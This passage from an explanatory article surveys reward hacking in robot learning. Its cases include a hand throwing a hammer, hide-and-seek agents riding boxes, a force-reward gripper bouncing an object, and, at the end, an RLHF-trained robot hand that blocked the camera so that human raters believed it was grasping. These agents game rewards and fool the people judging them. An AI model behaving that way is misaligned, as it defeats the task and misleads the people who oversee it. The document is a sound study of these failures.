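Irpan wrote that a designer could respond to the flipped brick by going back to a sparse reward, or by continuing to add terms and adjust coefficients until the right behaviour emerged. Irpan called the second approach "a very unfulfilling fight". Irpan also guessed from the number of terms in the Lego reward that it had taken a lot of time to design.

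Popov and colleagues compared four rewards for the full task, training ten agents with each. With the sparse reward, none made progress. With a reward of 0.25 for grasping and 1 for stacking, agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. When a reward for reaching the brick was added, they learned to grasp much sooner but got no further. Agents learned the whole task only with the complete reward, which included the smooth term that guides the first brick to the second. They needed fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours of practice on 16 robots.

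These results explain why the designers added extra reward terms despite the risk that the agent would exploit them. Every simpler reward they tried was less open to exploitation, but none produced an agent that could stack from the normal starting position.

The team's other remedy was to change where episodes began. In one set of experiments, some episodes started with both bricks on the table and others with a brick already in the hand. An agent that starts with the brick in its hand can reach the stacking reward by chance, and can then learn to pick up a brick in the other episodes because doing so leads to that reward. This improved the results for all three shaped rewards. Some agents now learned the full task even with the simple reward for grasping and stacking, but agents given the sparse reward still learned nothing.

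Agents trained with the sparse reward learned to stack when their starting positions covered the whole route to the goal. An already trained controller took a random number of steps at the start of each episode, and then the learning agent took over. In some episodes the brick was almost in place, so a small random movement could finish the stack. In others it was slightly further away, and the agent only had to reach a position from which it had already learned to succeed. The team also shortened the training episodes to 50 steps, but tested the agents on the full task with the usual 150. All ten agents learned to stack reliably within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots.

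This method avoids the three failures because a sparse reward for stacking gives nothing for a flip, a bad grip or a brick held in the air. However, it needs a controller that can already do the task. Popov and colleagues suggest that a human demonstrator could supply the starting positions instead, which moves the effort from writing a reward to providing demonstrations. The method also depends on the test for a completed stack, since a flaw in that test would affect every episode.

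In 1,000 trials from random starting positions, the final policies lifted the brick 99.2 percent of the time, stacked a brick already in the hand 98.2 percent of the time, and completed the full task 95.5 percent of the time. All of this was in simulation, which provides the exact positions of the bricks. A real robot would need cameras or other sensors to get this information for both the policy and the reward.

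### Robot stacking after 2017

Researchers still study how to handle Lego-like bricks. *BrickSim* (2026), a physics-based simulator for assemblies of interlocking bricks, cites the 2017 study. Several members of the original team later worked on other stacking tasks at DeepMind and changed how they used rewards for partial progress.

In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) argued that a shaped reward inevitably biases the solutions an agent can find. They kept rewards for simpler achievements, such as touching an object, moving it or bringing two objects close together, but did not add them to the reward for the main task. Instead, the agent learns a separate policy for each reward, and a scheduler decides which policy controls the arm for the next stretch of the episode. All the policies learn from the shared experience. For example, if the moving policy leaves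 the hand next to a brick, the lifting policy has a better chance of discovering its own reward.

This arrangement limits the damage from a faulty intermediate reward. If the lifting reward were also given for flipping a brick, the lifting policy would learn to flip bricks and would be of little use for exploration. The stacking policy would still be trained only on the stacking reward, so it would not be rewarded for flipping.

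Lee and colleagues returned to a single shaped reward, but defined its stages more strictly. Their robot had to stack a red object on a blue one, with a green object in the way, and many of the objects had slanted or rounded sides. The reward has five stages: grasping, lifting, hovering over the target, stacking and moving the gripper away. Each is worth up to 0.2 more than the one before. The lifting reward multiplies a grasp measure by a height measure, so the agent needs both. The height measure uses the object's centre and is zero below 5.5 cm. The grasp measure is 1 if a sensor in the gripper detects an object, and at most 0.5 if the gripper has only closed. An agent that turned an object over on the floor would earn nothing for lifting unless the object's centre rose above 5.5 cm, and even then it would earn no more than half without a detected grasp.

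The last stage discourages the agent from holding on to the object by rewarding it more for moving away from a completed stack than for staying there. On the real robot, a stack counted as successful only if the gripper was fully open, the centre of the red object was at least 2.5 cm above that of the blue one, and the two were within 3 cm horizontally. The team judged success at the end of the episode to exclude cases where the red object passed over the blue one and then fell off. Lee and colleagues remark that everyone knows what a stack looks like, but that it is "surprisingly difficult to define" for objects of many shapes.

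Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two approaches on real robots, without a simulator or human demonstrations. Following Riedmiller and colleagues, they gave each stage of Lee and colleagues' reward its own policy. The main task's sparse reward required the red object to be on the blue one and the gripper to be at least 10 cm away from it. After about 400,000 episodes, the final policy succeeded in 96 percent of trials on average across five sets of objects. The best earlier result on the same benchmark was 82 percent.

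One of those sets includes a blue object with sloping sides, which may end up in a position where nothing will balance on it. The robot then has to turn it over before stacking the red object on top. A penalty for flipping objects would have stopped the Lego arm from exploiting its reward, but here it would have discouraged a necessary step.

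## Objects thrown, struck and ridden

The arm that turned over its brick earned reward because the program measured height at the wrong point. A reward can also measure exactly what the designer cares about, such as the depth of a nail, without restricting how the agent achieves it. Simulated agents have thrown a hammer, knocked over a table, flung a pancake and ridden across a room on boxes. In other studies, throwing or hitting an object was a good way to do the task, so the motion alone does not show that anything went wrong.

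### The thrown hammer

Irpan retells a story from another researcher's talk about a simulated robot hand that had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. At first the reward depended on how far the nail had gone into the hole, and the hand punched the nail in without picking up the hammer. After the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained the policy, the hand picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

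Both rewards left out a condition that the researchers took for granted and that a person would not need to be told. The original reward did not require the hammer to be what hit the nail. The revised one required the hand to pick up the hammer, but not to hold on to it until it struck the nail.

Irpan, who never saw a video of the behaviour, warns that the story is secondhand. It also omits how often the hand earned the reward for picking up the hammer, which would help explain the throw. If the hand earned the reward once, at pickup, it lost none of that reward by letting go afterwards. If it earned the reward at every step in which it held the hammer, a throw would have ended that reward. But with a reward at every step, an agent can also earn more by holding on than by finishing the task, as the arm with the cup could.

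In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hand with 24 separately driven joints on a very similar task. The nail's position varies, and friction holds it with a force of up to 15 newtons. The task counts as successful when the whole nail is inside the board. This test does not involve the hammer either, so a hard enough punch or throw would pass.

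With a sparse reward for success, random movements never drove the nail in, so the agent learned nothing. The team then wrote a shaped reward and published its individual terms on the project's website rather than in the paper. One of the two algorithms they tried with this reward never learned the task. The other succeeded 90 percent of the time after 448 rounds of training, equivalent to about 50 hours of practice on a real hand. Its policy used the hammer, but the team called the way it gripped the hammer unnatural and described the movements they got from shaped rewards as erratic. They explain that people have a good idea of how to do such tasks but find it hard to express as a formula.

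The team also recorded 25 demonstrations by people doing the task in virtual reality with a glove that tracked their fingers. A policy that only imitated these recordings could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The team therefore trained the policy first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with only the sparse reward. An extra term in each reinforcement learning update pulled the policy towards the demonstrated actions. Its weight included a factor that shrank by 5 percent per round, so the pull faded as the policy improved. The hand reached 90 percent success after 55 rounds, or about six hours of practice, and its movements looked human.

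The demonstrations supplied the conditions that the success test leaves out, so nobody had to write them down. They started the policy close to human behaviour, where the nearest way to succeed is to swing the hammer, although throwing it would still have earned the reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues' results make Irpan's story more plausible but do not confirm it, because they report neither punching nor throwing, and Irpan does not name the researcher who gave the talk.

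### The table that came to the arm

Irpan heard another story from a friend who was training a simulated arm to reach towards a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, and the table wasn't anchored. The policy learned to slam the table so hard that it fell over, which moved the point too, and the point happened to land next to the end of the arm.

The designer had assumed that the distance to the target could change only if the arm moved. Anchoring the table would have made the assumption true. This account is also secondhand and relies on a lucky fall, but one may be enough in a simulator. If every episode starts with the arm and the table in the same positions, the same blow has much the same result each time, so training can reinforce it.

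A related case is easier to trace, because a copy of Krakovna's public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, attributes it to a report Chopra filed in 2018 about a simulated task called FetchPush. *Fetch*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for a set of such tasks, says the arm has to push a box to a goal position. Chopra's arm got the box there by moving the table under it, whereas in the case from Irpan's friend the table carried the target to the arm.

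### The pancake that stayed in the air

The developer of a simulated pancake robot described it in a post on a website run by Unity, which makes video game development software. Krakovna's list dates the post to 2018. The robot was a jointed arm holding a pancake in a pan. It earned a small reward for every frame of the simulation, and the session ended when the pancake hit the floor. The developer expected the arm to keep the pancake in the pan, but it flung the pancake as far as it could, which kept it in the air for longer.

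The developer adds that keeping the pancake in the pan would have earned more points. Flinging was therefore a local optimum, and simple physics may explain why the arm got stuck there. A pancake that slides off a pan one metre above the floor lands after about 0.45 seconds, while one thrown upwards from that height at 5 metres per second lands after about 1.2 seconds. An arm that moves at random soon loses the pancake, and each slightly harder throw then earns a little more. Balancing the pan earns more than a good throw only if the arm coordinates many movements.

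Krakovna's list includes the pancake robot, although it is meant to leave out merely poor solutions like this one. The entry also describes the robot throwing the pancake as high as possible, whereas the developer's firsthand account was that it threw the pancake as far as possible.

The developer fixed this by adding points for how close the pancake was to the centre of the pan. The arm then kept the pancake in the pan until the end of the session, with very shaky movements. This had already been the best behaviour, but now the arm got feedback about the pancake's position before it fell.

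The developer's next robot had to carry butter across a kitchen counter to a plate, and this time the reward formula was wrong. Reaching the plate gave the robot 2 points and ended the session. The developer had also set the reward for being close to the plate too high, so the robot drove as close as it could without finishing and stopped there to keep collecting that reward. The final version multiplies the closeness reward by 0.075 and subtracts 0.05 per frame. If closeness runs from 0 to 1, a robot waiting beside the plate still gains up to 0.025 per frame, so 80 frames of waiting could give it as many points as delivering the butter. The developer found that the robot now performed well, so the closeness reward may have been on a smaller scale, or discounting may have made waiting less attractive.

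An agent can also score well by dropping an object. Krakovna's list includes a four-legged robot that had to carry a ball on its back, from Otoro's 2017 blog post *Evolving stable strategies*. The robot dropped the ball into one of its leg joints and wiggled across the floor with it lodged there. The ball never fell to the ground, and the score apparently did not depend on where the robot carried it. An evolutionary algorithm produced this behaviour, not reinforcement learning, but the gap between the score and the intended task was of the same kind.

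### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

The best-documented exploits of movable objects come from a game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). An agent can grab and drag an object, or lock it in place so that only its own team can unlock it. Each game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and neither team earns any reward. At each later step, the hiders get 1 if all are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Neither team earns anything for touching an object.

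In early versions the arena had no edges. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. OpenAI's list of exploits, which Packt Hub reprinted, mentions a box instead of a wall and describes the behaviour as rare, so it is unclear how often this happened. The researchers put walls around the arena and added a penalty of −10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

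Whether such a penalty works depends on how often it applies. Hiders who stay out of sight for all 144 scoring steps earn 144 before discounting. A single penalty of 10 for running away would still leave them with 134, so running would remain an excellent strategy. A penalty of 10 at every step outside the square would make each of those steps worth −9, much worse than being seen. Baker and colleagues do not say which rule they used, but a single deduction would have been a weak deterrent without the walls.

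Hiders still used boxes as moving shields in some later experiments, in which the researchers removed the walls inside the arena and trained only one hider. Hiding behind a moving box earns the same reward as hiding in a fort, and the researchers regarded the moving shield simply as a less sophisticated strategy.

After about 25 million games in the full arena, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built anything. The researchers thought this would be the last stage.

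After about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to ride boxes. A seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. It then rode the box across the arena to the shelter, where it could jump over the wall.

A person standing on a box could not glide across the floor with it. People walk by pushing backwards on the ground, which pushes them forwards. Someone on a box pushes backwards on the box instead, so the person and the box move in opposite directions. The simulated agents have no feet, and the program moves them by applying a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground. Nothing receives an opposite push, so when an agent grabs the box beneath it, the force moves both of them. On level ground, moving agents this way looks like ordinary walking, so the shortcut was easy to overlook.

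The researchers report no change to the physics after agents discovered box riding. The hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this to about 458 million games. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and the hiders' average reward kept falling. A designer could have prevented box riding altogether by letting agents propel themselves only while touching the floor.

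Hiders and seekers also misused the ramps. Dharna and colleagues describe hiders pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle to send it through the wall, where the seekers could not reach it. According to OpenAI's list, seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Baker and colleagues do not describe a repair for either trick in the main arena. In a simpler arena with one corner room, agents lost reward for leaving the arena or taking an object out of it. The researchers do not link the penalty for removing objects to the vanishing ramps, but it would discourage that trick. Ramps could not be locked in this version, and the hiders learned to pull the ramp into their room and block the doors. This also kept the ramp from the seekers, without exploiting a fault in the physics.

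### When an unexpected solution is good enough

The team had mixed reactions to these discoveries. The researchers write in *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the project, that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box riding surprised the team but was "exciting" when it happened. The paper presents box riding as one of six strategies that emerged from competition, and later cites it as an example of unwanted behaviour that better environments should prevent.

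In another version of the game, the seekers earned reward by collecting food pellets, and the hiders had to protect the food. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and shut them in with boxes. This protected the food without breaking any law of physics. Baker and colleagues welcomed the strategy, which they called extremely efficient and effective.

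Throwing can also be the intended behaviour. The robot in Google's *Unifying Physics and Deep Learning with TossingBot* (2019) learned to grasp objects in order to throw them. A real robot arm learned to toss a pancake eight years before the simulated arm flung one, as Popular Science (2010) reported in *Robot Arm Wants Nothing More Than To Master the Art of the Flapjack-Flip*. Petar Kormushev and Sylvain Calinon guided the real arm through the movement by hand, and it then improved by reinforcement learning. After about 50 attempts, it could flip the pancake and catch it. It learned to be stiff for the throw and to give way for the catch, according to the project description, *A robot learning to flip pancakes*. The developer of the simulated arm later trained it to toss the pancake onto a plate.

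In two simulated studies, an agent threw or struck an object, which the researchers had not asked for but accepted. In *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani (2019) trained a robot arm to move a box to a target on the far side of a low wall or a ditch. In most of their experiments, the target was out of the arm's reach. The arm received −1 at every step until the box was on the target and 0 after that, so a 60-step episode could return anything from −60 to 0. The researchers chose this sparse reward partly because a more detailed one would have steered the arm towards their own solution.

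The researchers expected the arm to throw the box, but the arm first learned to punch it. The simulated box was slightly elastic, so when the arm pressed it hard against the table and released the pressure, the box sprang over the obstacle towards the target. The policy's inputs did not include the elasticity, so the arm could discover it only through trial and error. The arm later learned to grab and throw the box as well, which often earned more reward. In its best episodes it finished in about ten steps, six of which it needed to reach the box.

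Vargas and colleagues were delighted with the punch and called it creative. They wanted the box on the target and did not mind how it got there. They acknowledge that the quality of the simulation limits their study. This matters particularly for the punch, because if a real box were stiffer than the simulated one, it would stay on the table, and the punch would be exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics, much like riding a box.

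The other study is closer to the hammer story. In *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, Nguyen and Choe (2020) trained an arm to pick up a tool and use it to drag an object, initially out of reach, to the bottom of an arena. The tool was shaped like a T, an L or an I (a straight stick). The arm earned small rewards for reaching the tool, grasping it and touching the object with it. When the object reached the bottom, the arm earned 300, plus 3 for each unused step out of 500.

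The speed bonus removed any reason for the arm to delay. Holding the tool against the object without finishing earned at most 3 per step, the same as the bonus for each step saved, so finishing was always worth about 300 more than waiting, even before discounting. The butter robot's original reward had no safeguard against delay.

However, the arm could earn the reward for finishing without holding the tool. In 100 test episodes with each tool, it succeeded 62 times with the T, 50 with the L and 45 with the stick. In five of its successes with the stick and one with the L, it threw the tool at the object and knocked it to the bottom. In another five successes with the stick, it swung the stick like a bat to hit the object. It never threw the T, whose hooks made dragging easier. Nguyen and Choe suggest that the arm may have thrown a tool when its grip was weak and it was about to lose hold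 anyway.

Neither the reward in this study nor the revised reward in Irpan's story required the agent to keep hold of the tool. Nguyen and Choe wanted to see what uses of a tool would emerge, so a thrown stick was an interesting result, whereas the researchers in Irpan's story wanted a hand that could hammer. An unexpected solution is a failure when it breaks a condition the designer cares about, whether or not anyone wrote the condition down. Surprise does not reliably identify failures, since Vargas and colleagues were as surprised by the punch as Baker and colleagues were by the riders.

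Designers can especially easily forget two kinds of condition when they work in a simulator. The first is that the solution has to work with real physics, which rules out riding boxes and pushing ramps through walls. The second is that the solution has to leave the robot and its surroundings in an acceptable state. Every new episode puts the hammer back within reach, so the agent loses nothing by throwing it, whereas a carpenter's robot would have to fetch it before the next nail. A simulated hand can also punch nails repeatedly without being hurt, unless the designer has simulated damage and penalised it in the reward.

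## Damaged objects and rewards that leave out force

Each new episode restores a crushed object, just as it puts a thrown hammer back, so the damage does not carry over. If the reward depends only on where the object is, crushing it does not lower the agent's reward during the episode either. Such damage is a *side effect*, a change that the task does not require and the reward does not measure. Designers can add a penalty for force, but in several experiments robots trained with this penalty never touched the object.

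### Why a crushed object earns full reward

In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up tofu. Their task reward has four terms: the gripper's closeness to the tofu, the tofu's height, its closeness to the goal, and its arrival there. All four depend only on positions, so at the goal the arm receives the same reward for a block it has half crushed as for an intact one.

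Training may even favour rougher handling, because a tight grip makes the object less likely to slip and a fast movement brings the reward sooner, so discounting reduces it less. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) notes that agents trained only to maximise reward often settle on fast, high-impact movements. These movements may maximise return and still damage the robot or its surroundings.

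Most robot simulators don't show this damage because they treat objects as rigid bodies, which cannot bend, dent or break. They calculate contact forces only to work out how objects move. One simulated care robot pressed a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, a force that would leave no mark on a rigid body. A policy can therefore look flawless in simulation but cause damage when it runs on a real robot.

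*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage tracking to two existing simulators. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses health when the load on it exceeds a threshold. In one experiment, a policy learned from scratch to put down a plate. The task reward, described in the appendix, was the negative distance to the goal plus a bonus for success. With this reward alone, the policy almost never completed the task safely. With a penalty for damage, it did so more than 80 percent of the time.

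The add-on only keeps a tally, and the plate never cracks. Simulating the cracks takes far more computation. Feng and Luan (2026), in *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics*, explain that an established method for simulating fracture is too slow for reinforcement learning, which can need millions of frames. Their simulator calculates new cracks only in a small region around the tool, and they train their policies on rigid bodies first.

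### Torn paper and broken connectors

Robots have torn real objects while learning. *Robotic Paper Wrapping by Learning Force Control* (Hanai, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm trained to wrap a box in paper. When the arm pressed creases against the box, the initial policies tore the paper in 41 of 80 attempts, and the trained ones in 2 of 80. The reward already included a penalty for tearing and a term for applying the right force, so it did not cause the tearing. The initial policies had not yet learned to control the force. In another comparison, the agent could learn only to follow positions, not to adjust the force settings, and the paper tore in 20 of 40 attempts.

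Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, report that deep reinforcement learning repeatedly destroyed real components during a two-year study of 22 tasks, such as inserting plugs, keys and electrical connectors. They attribute the damage to policies that lacked the necessary knowledge of the robot's body and physical contact, and so applied force too imprecisely or in the wrong direction. This is a different fault from a reward that leaves out force.

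Nobody appears to have documented a policy that tore an object because its reward depended only on position. The risk is clear in surgery, where a robot may have to pull tissue aside. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024) states that the robot must do this without ripping the tissue, yet its grasping rewards are based on distances and a one-time bonus for a successful grasp. The closest experimental evidence concerns objects that robots pressed or squeezed too hard.

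### The penalty that stopped all contact

Huang and colleagues used a simulated robot hand with five fingers and a touch sensor on each fingertip. The hand had to press a block with more than 5 newtons (N) of force, which earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Agents trained on this reward alone learned quickly but struck the block hard.

The team then added a penalty for *impact*, defined as the increase in force from one time step to the next:

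m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

where fₜ is the force that the sensor measures at step t. Since a hand cannot press anything without some impact, the penalty is very small for light impacts and rises steeply for heavier ones. For each finger, it is

penalty = −m × (1 − a(m)), with a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

The function a(m) expresses how acceptable an impact is, from nearly 1 for a light touch to nearly 0 for a blow.

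| Increase in force in one step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 N | −0.02 |
| 1 N | −0.12 |
| 2 N | −1.00 |
| 5 N | −4.99 |

If one finger goes from no contact to 5 N in a single step, it loses about 5 and gains 1, for a return of about −4. If it increases the force by 0.5 N at a time, it reaches 5 N in ten steps, or half a second, and loses only 0.24 in total, for a return of about 0.76 before discounting. Never touching the block returns 0. The gentle press therefore has the highest return, as the designers intended.

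Yet the agents trained with this penalty never succeeded, because they learned to avoid all contact. Suppose that in episodes where an untrained hand touches the block, it bumps it three times at 2 N each, and that it completes the task in one out of 20 of those episodes. Episodes with contact then return −3 + 0.05, or −2.95, on average, while episodes without contact return 0. Training therefore makes contact rarer, and the agent never gets the practice it needs to discover the gentle press. Avoiding contact becomes a local optimum, because the task reward outweighs the penalty only once the agent is skilled.

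The team restored learning with a *curiosity reward*, an extra reward for experiences that the agent cannot yet predict. Five neural networks learned to predict the impact penalty, and the agent earned more when they predicted it poorly. It received this reward only when there was a penalty, and therefore only when it touched something. The extra reward cancelled most of the penalty for light impacts but shrank to almost nothing for heavy ones, so the agent had no reason to seek out hard blows.

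Agents with this reward learned the task as quickly as those with no penalty, and pressed the block more gently. A more general curiosity reward, given for any surprising joint movement or touch reading, did not work as well. With it, the hand tried unusual postures but seldom touched the block.

The researchers also measured impacts in simulations without a task reward. With general curiosity alone, the largest impact in an episode was typically between 5 and 15 N. Adding the penalty reduced it to between 0 and 5 N, whichever kind of curiosity the agent had. They then repeated the pressing task on a real hand, with a foam block attached to a force sensor. Within 25,000 steps, about 21 minutes of movement, agents trained with the penalty and a reward for curiosity about the penalty learned to press the block with smaller impacts than agents trained on the task reward alone.

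A penalty for breakage can cause the same avoidance. In a harder version of the task, an impact above 3 N broke the block and ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5. Agents given only these rewards broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it, although the reward for success was ten times as large as the penalty. If every touch leads to one or the other, touching has a positive expected reward only when more than one attempt in 11 succeeds, and untrained agents succeed less often than that. The breakage penalty is also the same for an impact of 4 N as for one of 10 N, so it doesn't signal that a lighter touch is better. The impact penalty does, and agents that received it together with the curiosity reward learned to press the fragile block.

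Later teams have met the same problem and solved it in other ways. In *HydroShear* (2026), policies for inserting pegs, packing blocks and shelving books avoided contact with the goal when training included a contact penalty from the start. The team therefore trained the policies without the penalty until they succeeded, and only then added it. The penalty was still needed because rough movements could tear the soft gel on the robot's touch sensors. *CADRE* (2025) similarly takes policies that have learned to catch objects in simulation and trains them further to use less force, since running them directly on a real hand would be unsafe.

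In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robotic arm to push a wooden block to a target. With a sparse reward alone, the simulated arm sometimes shoved the block so hard that it slid to the target by itself, or rolled the block there. The team subtracted 0.2 from the reward for each step with a force of 50 N or more and added 0.2 for each step in which the fingertips touched the block. The arm learned best with both terms.

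### From impact to stress

A penalty on impact does not prevent slow crushing. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, a finger that raises its force to 50 N in steps of 0.5 N incurs a total penalty of only 2.4, less than half the penalty for a single jump to 5 N. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that impact is only one aspect of gentleness and suggest penalising total force as well.

Ikemura and colleagues penalised the *stress* inside the object, the internal force per unit of area. Their simulator represents tofu as many particles and calculates how hard the surrounding material pushes, pulls and shears each one. A standard engineering formula combines these values into one number per particle, the von Mises stress, measured in pascals.

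The designers then had to combine thousands of stress values into one penalty. The maximum tracks breakage most closely, but it varies too much between runs. The mean is steadier but can miss local damage. It is nearly the same for a firm grip across the whole block as for a pinch at one corner, which is much more likely to break the tofu. As a compromise, the designers added 0.8 times the median of the highest 10 percent of values to 0.2 times the overall mean. The penalty is proportional to the square of this sum. With the published settings, a combined stress of 10,000 pascals gives a penalty of 0.83 per step, and half that stress gives 0.21.

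The penalty might stop an agent from learning because holding an open gripper around the tofu earns up to 0.3 per step for being close and causes no stress. A clumsy squeeze that reduces the reward by 0.83 leaves the agent worse off until it can also lift the tofu.

The team used two methods to get past this stage. One was a *curriculum*, a sequence of training tasks of increasing difficulty. The agent first practised on a rigid object the same shape as the tofu, then switched to the soft tofu with the stress penalty. This also saved time, because soft objects are slow to simulate and the agent can learn to approach an object without them. The team also mixed in 20 demonstrations in which a person steered the simulated arm from a keyboard.

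The table gives results for picking up a cylinder of tofu in simulation. Peak stress is the highest value for any particle during a successful episode, averaged over episodes.

| Training | Success | Peak stress (pascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 90% | 32,879 |
| Task reward and curriculum | 97% | 25,427 |
| Task reward and stress penalty | 0% | none measured |
| Stress penalty and curriculum | 90% | 22,575 |
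| Stress penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 17,774 |
| Stress penalty, curriculum and demonstrations | 98% | 16,915 |
| Imitation of the demonstrations only | 44% | 13,413 |

The penalty alone prevented the agent from ever picking up the tofu. Combined with the curriculum and demonstrations, the penalty halved the peak stress without reducing success. The benefit was less consistent when the arm had to push the tofu across a table. In that task, the peak stress was 6,563 pascals with all three, 5,935 with the curriculum alone, and 4,860 with the penalty and demonstrations.

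The policies then controlled a real arm without further training. Those trained with the penalty and demonstrations, with or without the curriculum, moved real tofu without visible damage, while the others damaged it or failed. To avoid wasting food, the team did not repeat these trials and instead measured gentleness with a foam block soaked in 21 grams of water. In ten attempts each, the policy trained on the task reward alone and the one trained with the penalty and demonstrations both picked up the foam every time. Both would have counted as complete successes under a reward based on position, but the task-reward policy squeezed out 42 percent of the water and the other squeezed out 10 percent. Adding the curriculum made the result worse, as that policy squeezed out 22 percent and failed once.

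### Measuring force and setting the weight

The foam was necessary because a real robot cannot directly measure the stress inside an object. Ikemura and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating stress only during training in simulation, but the policy depends on how closely the simulated tofu resembles the real material. Balaji and colleagues had to judge damage by eye when they moved their policies to a real arm. Voigt and Haddadin point out that cameras do not reliably reveal friction, clamping or deformation, and that the force readings available on standard arms are estimates based on a model of the robot. Accurate force control remains largely unsolved in tendon-driven surgical tools, according to *Hybrid Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Sensorless, High-Precision Force Regulation* (2026).

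Touch and force sensors help, but Lin and colleagues found them so hard to calibrate that they reduced each reading to on or off. So their arm received no penalty for pressing with 49 N but the full 0.2 penalty for pressing with 50 N.

Even with perfect sensors, the designer would have to decide how heavily to penalize a given amount of force. The robot crushes the object if the penalty is too small, and may never learn to pick it up if the penalty is too large. Huang and colleagues would ideally have based their penalty on the probability of damage, but they had too little data on breakages, so they chose a curve by hand.

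The right setting also changes with the material. Hanai and colleagues trained their policies further on thicker and thinner paper, and the folding force the policies learned ranged from 12.4 N for the thickest paper to 1.5 N for the thinnest, which still tore in 12 of 80 attempts at pressing a crease. Balaji and colleagues' add-on requires someone to enter damage thresholds for each object, though they hope language models can take over this job.

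A reward that includes force can also be hacked. *TIAGo RL* (2023) describes a simulated gripper that earned more reward the closer its grasp force was to a target. The trained agent averaged −147 per episode, better than a conventional force controller's −198. The researchers saw it bouncing the object back and forth between its fingers, never holding it steadily.

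## The gripper that only appeared to grasp

In most of the cases so far, a designer wrote a formula for progress that left something out. A designer can instead ask people to judge the agent's behaviour, train a neural network to predict their judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. OpenAI suggested human ratings as a remedy for the circling boat, and researchers have used the method to teach behaviours that would be hard to describe in a formula. But the method rewards whatever looks right to the judge, and in one early experiment a robot hand earned its reward by hovering in front of an object it was supposed to pick up.

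### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a policy network and a *reward model* at the same time. The reward model is a second network that predicts reward from what the agent observes and does. While the policy practised, the program selected pairs of one- to two-second clips and showed them to a person. The person picked the better clip or called them equally good. If the person couldn't compare them, the program discarded the pair. The reward model learned from the answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the predicted rewards. The team asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

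Since nobody supplies a number, the reward model has to infer rewards from choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over clip 1 and clip 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

and P₂, the probability for clip 2, is 1 − P₁. If the two sums are equal, P₁ is 50 percent. If R₁ is higher by 1, P₁ is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, P₁ is 95 percent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference in points predicting who will win.

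Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

loss = −Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

where the sum covers all comparisons so far. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose clip 2, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5. Suppose the model gives clip 1 a probability of 73 percent. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person did choose clip 1, and 1.31 if the person chose clip 2. To reduce the loss, the model has to predict more reward for whatever the preferred clips contain.

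People sometimes press the wrong button, so the team assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. The predicted probability of any choice therefore never falls below 5 percent, which limits how much a single mistake can add to the loss. The team also trained several reward models, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

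On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons per game had more mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

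The team also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In the racing game Enduro, the raters' preferences worked as a shaping reward. Agents seldom overtake another car by chance, but the raters favoured any clip that showed progress towards overtaking. The resulting agent outperformed one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's score.

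### One camera and no depth

In a blog post that Dharna and colleagues quote, members of the team also described a robot that was meant to pick up objects. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the target, which made it appear to be gripping the object. The evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and preferred these clips.

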